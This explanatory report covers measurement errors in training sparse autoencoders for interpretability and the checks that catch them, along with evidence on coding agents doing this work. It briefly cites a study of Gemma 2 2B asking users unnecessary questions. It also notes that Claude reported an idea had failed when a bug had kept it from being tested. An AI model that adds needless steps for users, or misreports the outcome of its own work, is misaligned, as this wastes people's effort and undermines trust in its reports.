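An SAE will train on almost any large collection of vectors. If an engineer makes a mistake when collecting activations, the loss usually still falls, but the SAE learns a dictionary for the wrong vectors. In *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) describes six measurement failures from his own research on how models refuse requests. Each one returned a plausible number instead of an error message. Such mistakes are one reason specialists are still needed, even where an agent or a library can write the code.

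### Activations matched to the wrong token

Suppose a program stores each activation one position too late, so the activation for "Paris" is filed under the next word. An SAE doesn't use the text during training, so it learns the same dictionary and reconstructs just as well as it would with the correct positions. The error matters when someone labels the latents, because a latent for cities will seem to be active on the word after a city, and a labelling model may describe it as "words that follow a place name".

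A shift in token position does more harm to a transcoder, because it learns from pairs of vectors. If the inputs and outputs come from separate captures and only one is shifted, the transcoder learns to predict the MLP's output for a neighbouring token. Neighbouring activations are similar, so it will partly succeed, and the bug will look like ordinary poor performance.

Yeung ran two checks after every change to his pipeline.

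- In the identity check, he compared a cache with itself, which should give a correlation of exactly 1. It did, over 500,000 tokens.
- In the misalignment check, he shifted one copy by a single token. The correlation fell to between 0.15 and 0.38.

The identity check detects randomness in the pipeline but not faults that affect both copies equally. The misalignment check shows that the comparison can detect a shift. Neither can detect that the cache itself is off by one, because both sides come from the same cache. To detect that error, an engineer has to compare the cache with a slow but trusted capture of the same text, such as a plain hook on the Hugging Face model. A correlation in Yeung's low range would then suggest a shift. His figures come from GPT-2 and Pythia-1.4B, so a team working on another model should measure its own range.

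Inference servers can break the link between activations and the text that produced them. Goodfire had to split each flattened batch back into separate texts and reassemble long documents from chunks. If the code splits a batch one row too early, every later text in that batch gets some activations from its neighbour. The dictionary may still be good, but its top-activating examples will be partly nonsense.

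A simple test is to store the token numbers with the activations, rerun the texts of a few hundred records from the finished cache, and compare the results. The sample should include documents that arrived in several chunks and texts from the end of a batch, because short texts that the server handled alone would pass even if the code were wrong.

### Hooks on the wrong side of a normalisation

Transformers rescale their activations at several points in each layer. Many recent models use RMSNorm, which divides a vector by its root-mean-square size and multiplies each channel by a learned number $\gamma$:

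$$\text{norm}(x) = \frac{\gamma}{\text{rms}(x)} \odot x.$$

The vectors before and after normalization have the same width, so a hook on the wrong side causes no error, but their values can differ a lot. For example, RMSNorm maps (6, 2) and (3, 1) to the same vector. A latent trained on the vectors before normalization would activate twice as strongly on (6, 2), although both have the same effect on the rest of the model.

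Whether to read activations before or after a normalisation can vary even within one set of dictionaries. In *Gemma Scope 2*, Google DeepMind read the attention outputs before a normalisation and the MLP outputs after one. Someone who hooks the wrong side will pass vectors of the wrong magnitude to the dictionary. JumpReLU thresholds are fixed after training, so too many or too few latents will be active.

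Reblitz-Richardson measured how large such an error can be in OLMo 3 7B, which normalises each block's output before adding it to the residual stream. He added up what every attention head and MLP block contributed to a direction linked with refusal, then divided the total by the actual change in the residual stream. The ratio should have been 1, but it was 3.05 because his code had skipped the normalisation. His automatic check missed the error because it only rejected ratios below 0.90. With the normalisation included, the ratio was 0.9999, and he now also rejects ratios above 1.10.

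His work was on attribution, but a similar sum can test hooks for SAE training. The residual stream before a layer, plus the outputs of the layer's attention and MLP blocks, should equal the residual stream after it. If a hook reads either output on the wrong side of a normalisation, the two will not match.

Layer numbers can cause similar trouble. Hugging Face's list of hidden states starts with the token embeddings, so entry 6 is the output of the module numbered 5. *How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers* (2026) describes checking this numbering for several Llama and Mistral models. It also warns that two sets of hooks on the same layers can call each other, which can crash the program or fill the output with NaN, a marker for an invalid number. The fix was to attach one hook at a time and always remove it, even when the run failed.

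### Libraries that change the weights

Older versions of TransformerLens changed a model's weights by default. One of these changes, centring, subtracts the mean from the weights that write to the residual stream, according to TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.weight_processing module*. An activation of (3, 1, 2) would become (1, −1, 0). GPT-2's normalisation subtracts the mean anyway, so its predictions stay the same, and a test that compares only predictions won't detect the change.

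Decode Research recommends turning centring off for SAE training, so that the dictionary fits the original model. Version 3 no longer changes the weights by default, so code copied from an older project may now produce different activations.

Zavattari, Tommasi and Prencipe (2026) describe an error of this kind in *Human Interventions as Labels*. They used a *Gemma Scope* dictionary to study why Gemma 2 2B asks users unnecessary questions. Their software had altered the model's weights, but the dictionary was trained on activations from the original model. The number of active latents looked normal, but the reconstruction error was 8.65 on a scale where always guessing the average activation scores 1.

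The team found the bug by auditing the code, but fixing it only lowered the error to 8.58. The error measure was also flawed. It divides the reconstruction error by the variance between prompts, which was very small because the prompts came in nearly identical pairs. The team replaced it with a measure relative to the size of the activations. They never measured how much the bug had affected their later analysis.

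The best test is to compare activations at the chosen site with those from the original Hugging Face model. TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Compatibility Mode* describes a setting, `no_processing=True`, that keeps the library's hook names but leaves the weights unchanged. If the activations match with this setting and differ without it, the weight changes cause the mismatch. If they differ in both cases, the problem is in the library's version of the forward pass.

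The match may not be exact. In a mixture-of-experts model, each token uses only a few of many small networks called experts. TransformerLens' *Special Cases* explains that a tiny rounding error can change which expert the model selects, which causes a much larger error. Engineers therefore have to decide how large a difference to accept, and a generous tolerance could hide a real bug.

### First tokens and chat markers

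In many models the first token's activation vector is far longer than the rest. Suppose it is 50 times as long as the others in a text of 1,024 tokens. Its squared length is then 2,500 times theirs, or about 71% of the total. A dictionary that reconstructed only this vector would seem to explain most of the variance, and much of the training would go toward reconstructing it.

Software can change which token comes first. TransformerLens adds a special beginning-of-text token by default, even for models trained without one, according to its *transformer_lens.model_bridge.bridge module*. If an SAE's training data included this token and a user leaves it out, the first real word takes its place and may get an activation that was rare in the SAE's training data.

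An engineer can find the problem by calculating the reconstruction error separately for each position in the text. Google DeepMind excluded padding and the tokens that mark the start and end of a text when it measured the quality of its SAEs. An off-by-one error in this step would remove an ordinary token and keep the one with extreme activations.

Excluding the first token may not be enough. Reblitz-Richardson found that one channel accounted for 59% of the residual stream's variance in Qwen2.5-7B and 32% in Llama 3.1 8B, but no channel accounted for more than 1.4% in OLMo 3 7B. Activations at the markers in chat prompts can also be unusual. At the last marker before the answer, they effectively used only about 9 to 15 dimensions, compared with 27 to 97 on ordinary text.

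This could explain why a dictionary trained on web text might do badly on these markers. Zavattari and colleagues found that a *Gemma Scope* dictionary left 87% of the variance unexplained at the final formatting token, compared with 34% on ordinary tokens. They used only five prompts, three of them identical, so the exact numbers are unreliable. But researchers often read activations at this position to predict what a model is about to do, so the dictionary's performance there is worth testing separately.

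### Partial sums from one GPU

Under tensor parallelism, each GPU computes a partial MLP output that is as wide as the full activation. With eight GPUs, an engineer can't tell from the shape that this output is missing the contributions of seven eighths of the neurons. An SAE trained on one GPU's partial output can learn only what that GPU's neurons contribute.

An engineer can test whether a hook is reading partial sums by running one forward pass and comparing the same activation on two GPUs. If the two vectors differ, the sums are partial.

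Goodfire also warns against the opposite mistake, saving the complete vector from every GPU. With eight GPUs, the cache would contain eight copies of each activation, so a cache of 3 billion activations would have only 375 million different ones. Counting repeated token positions would immediately reveal the duplication.

### Splicing the reconstruction back into the model

SAEBench's core test puts the SAE's reconstructions back into the model and measures the model's loss, which can expose several of these errors. Reconstruction error only compares the SAE's output with its input, so it can be very low even when the input is wrong.

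The splice has to use a separate, trusted copy of the model. If one faulty hook both reads a partial sum and writes the reconstruction back to the same place, the two mistakes can cancel and the model will work normally. An SAE trained on altered weights will also pass if the test uses the altered model. The original Hugging Face model is usually the safest choice.

Engineers can use two controls to check that the splice works. Putting the original activations back should leave the loss unchanged, and putting them back one token late should make it much worse. Engineers also need a comparable dictionary to judge the result against. Google DeepMind found that residual-stream SAEs consistently increased the model's loss more than attention and MLP SAEs did, although they left about the same share of variance unexplained.

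The splice can't check the link between activations and text, because it doesn't use the stored text. It also misses faults in the trusted copy. Zavattari and colleagues found that their software's version of OLMo 3 had an empty attention weight, so different prompts produced exactly the same activation at the last token. They now run two different prompts before every experiment and stop if the activations match.

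Comparing two dictionaries requires a control for chance matches. Yeung matched each latent with the most similar of 12,288 latents in another SAE, and with so many candidates, some matches could be luck. To check, he shuffled the candidates' activity and repeated the search. Many matches after shuffling would have meant that the matching method was unreliable. Simple shuffling removed every match, and a stricter version that preserved which latents were active together added at most 0.06 percentage points to the agreement.

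All these tests are short programs that a coding agent could write and run after every change. It is harder to know which tests a project needs and to notice when one is too weak, as with Reblitz-Richardson's one-sided limit.

### Agents on GPU kernels

Agents have already done well on GPU kernels, which are easy to check. In *Agentic Kernel Optimization*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2026) had a group of coding agents write kernels for Nvidia's B200 GPUs without any hand-written CUDA, the language engineers normally use for this. Their kernel for mixture-of-experts layers ran 1.71 times as fast as the one in the FlashInfer library, compared with 1.68 times for the best entry in the contest's agent-assisted track.

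People still supplied working PyTorch versions, the benchmark and a short set of optimisation techniques, but a team that needs a faster SAE kernel could supply the same things. Another task in the contest was to find the highest-scoring entries in a long list, which a TopK SAE also has to do.

Expert knowledge can still improve the GPU kernels that models write. *D2K-Bench* (2026) gave five models 26 GPU tasks, with and without an expert's design for each. The designs raised the share of correct kernels from 93.1% to 98.5%. For the three models that solved every task both times, including GPT-6 Astra, the average speed-up rose by about 47% with the designs, from 1.69 to 2.49 times.

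How well agents compare with human engineers depends on how good the human code is. *KernelShift* (2026) tested agents on kernels for Arm processors. Expert-written kernels in two popular libraries reached 7% to 8% of the hardware's theoretical limit, and the best agents' kernels reached two to three times that. But expert-written kernels in a third library, KleidiAI, reached 43%, more than any agent's. That comparison covers only six kernels, all for CPUs, so it is weaker evidence about the GPU kernels that SAE training uses.

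Distributed training is harder to judge from these results. An agent can check that a small dictionary gives the same loss and gradients when split over eight GPUs as it does on one. But it has to run the code on 512 GPUs to find out whether it is fast at that scale, and each failed attempt wastes far more computation than a slow kernel does. The agents in the Sakana AI project described earlier could change how the work was distributed, but they had only two GPUs.

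### What Anthropic and METR reported

Claude wrote over 90% of Anthropic's code contributions in September, according to the company's October 2026 securities filing, as reported in Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (October 2026). Daily code per engineer in the third quarter was more than 45 times the 2024 level, and engineers increasingly directed and reviewed code instead of writing it line by line.

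Anthropic has one of the largest interpretability teams, so Claude very likely writes much of that team's code too. But the figure covers the whole company, and it doesn't measure how much of the work Claude does. An engineer might spend a day finding out that activations came from the wrong side of a normalisation, then change one line to fix it. Even if Claude wrote that line, the engineer would have done the difficult part.

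In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026), METR, an independent evaluator with access to Anthropic's internal data, estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It attributed most of the speed-up to AI helping with research. Outsiders can't fully check this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

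Much SAE engineering is well specified, including the hooks and sparse kernels discussed earlier. If METR's estimate is right, agents will soon do more of this work, and any task they couldn't do in 2025 is worth retrying. The estimate is less useful for tasks where nobody has written down what a correct result looks like.

There is little direct evidence of agents failing at interpretability systems work. The UK AI Security Institute found that agents could add hooks to its vLLM plug-in but struggled to reason about vLLM's internals, though newer models may do better. Zavattari and colleagues developed their software with an AI coding assistant and found five bugs, two of which would have led to false conclusions. They don't report whether the assistant or a person introduced each bug. AI can also help with checking. They had another AI model try to refute their claims, and its six findings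 led them to add controls and strengthen their statistics.

### Job notices and credits

Employers' requirements are also evidence that this work needs specialists. In a job notice from around June 2025, *Research Engineer, Interpretability*, Anthropic asked for 5 to 10 or more years of experience building software and offered $315,000 to $560,000 a year. Typical projects include collecting and shuffling petabytes of activations, spreading training over many GPUs, and building a tool that lets researchers read a model's activations from a notebook.

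The notice calls for only some experience of AI research and lists large distributed systems as a useful extra. This suggests that general systems engineering was scarcer than knowledge of SAEs, so agents that improve at ordinary systems work should also improve at this work. Anthropic encourages its staff to use AI on the job. The notice is more than a year older than the filing, so it is good evidence of what the work involved in 2025 but weak evidence that it still needs as many people.

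In the post about its Kimi K2 system, Goodfire calls engineering core to interpretability and says it is hiring engineers. Its examples of the work include buffer sizes, disk speed and accurate metadata. Companies that are hiring have a reason to make their problems sound difficult, but Goodfire describes the system in enough detail to show that the difficulty was real.

The credits in *Gemma Scope 2* show how much work one good codebase can save. McDougall led most of the project and wrote the visualisations and interpretability tests. He adapted training code designed mainly by Lieberum and Varma, with significant contributions from Conmy. For the single-layer models, the team used the same methods as in the first release for shuffling and for dividing work between devices. Google DeepMind still found the engineering harder than the first time, mainly because of the dictionaries that cover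 several layers.

The specialists' work on the first release therefore remained useful long after that release, but the new kind of dictionary needed more specialist work. The paper dates from September 2025, so it can't show whether a current agent could have made the same changes.

### Three reasons a task may stay with specialists

A task can still need specialist engineers because it is technically hard, because its errors are hard to see, or because it requires a private model or a large cluster. The table sorts the main stages by these reasons. The sorting is a judgement based on the evidence so far, and the first column will probably change fastest.

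| Stage | Technically hard | Errors hard to see | Special access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capturing activations on one GPU | No | Yes | No |
| Capturing from a trillion-parameter open model | Yes | Yes | Rented GPUs |
| Capturing from a closed model | Yes | Yes | The company's model and servers |
| Storing and shuffling petabytes | Yes | Partly | Large, fast storage |
| Compressing a cache | No | Yes | No |
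| Keeping latents in use | For very wide dictionaries | No | No |
| Writing sparse kernels | Yes | No | One suitable GPU |
| Splitting a dictionary over hundreds of GPUs | Yes | Partly | A large cluster |
| Labelling and comparing dictionaries | No | Yes | No |

Technical difficulty alone is the weakest reason to need a specialist engineer. Sparse kernels are hard to write but easy to check, and agents already write good ones. Most of the work of keeping latents in use is also hard but easy to check, because the training code can count dead latents at every step. A specialist can still save time by suggesting a design, as in *D2K-Bench*, but a team without a specialist can probably get a usable result.

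Stages where errors are hard to see need expertise even when the code is short. Compressing a cache takes a few lines, but in Yeung's experiments it changed many latents while barely changing reconstruction error. Labelling errors are also easy to miss because a wrong label can be plausible. In the previous section, Claude reported that an idea had failed, although a bug had kept it from being tested. An experienced person is most useful for choosing the tests and reading some of the raw data. Agents and beginners can run the tests once they exist, so including them in shared libraries could replace much of this specialist work.

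Better agents don't give outside researchers access to closed models, though an agent working inside Anthropic or OpenAI may have everything it needs. Access to large clusters is a similar barrier to training the widest dictionaries.

With open models, however, anyone who can pay can rent the hardware. At $2 per GPU-hour, Goodfire's 480 GPU-hours on Kimi K2 Thinking would cost about $1,000, far less than employing an engineer to build the system. A well-tested public version of the system would therefore remove most of the obstacle for other teams. Someone would still have to maintain it as inference servers change and check its activations against those from a trusted copy of each new model.
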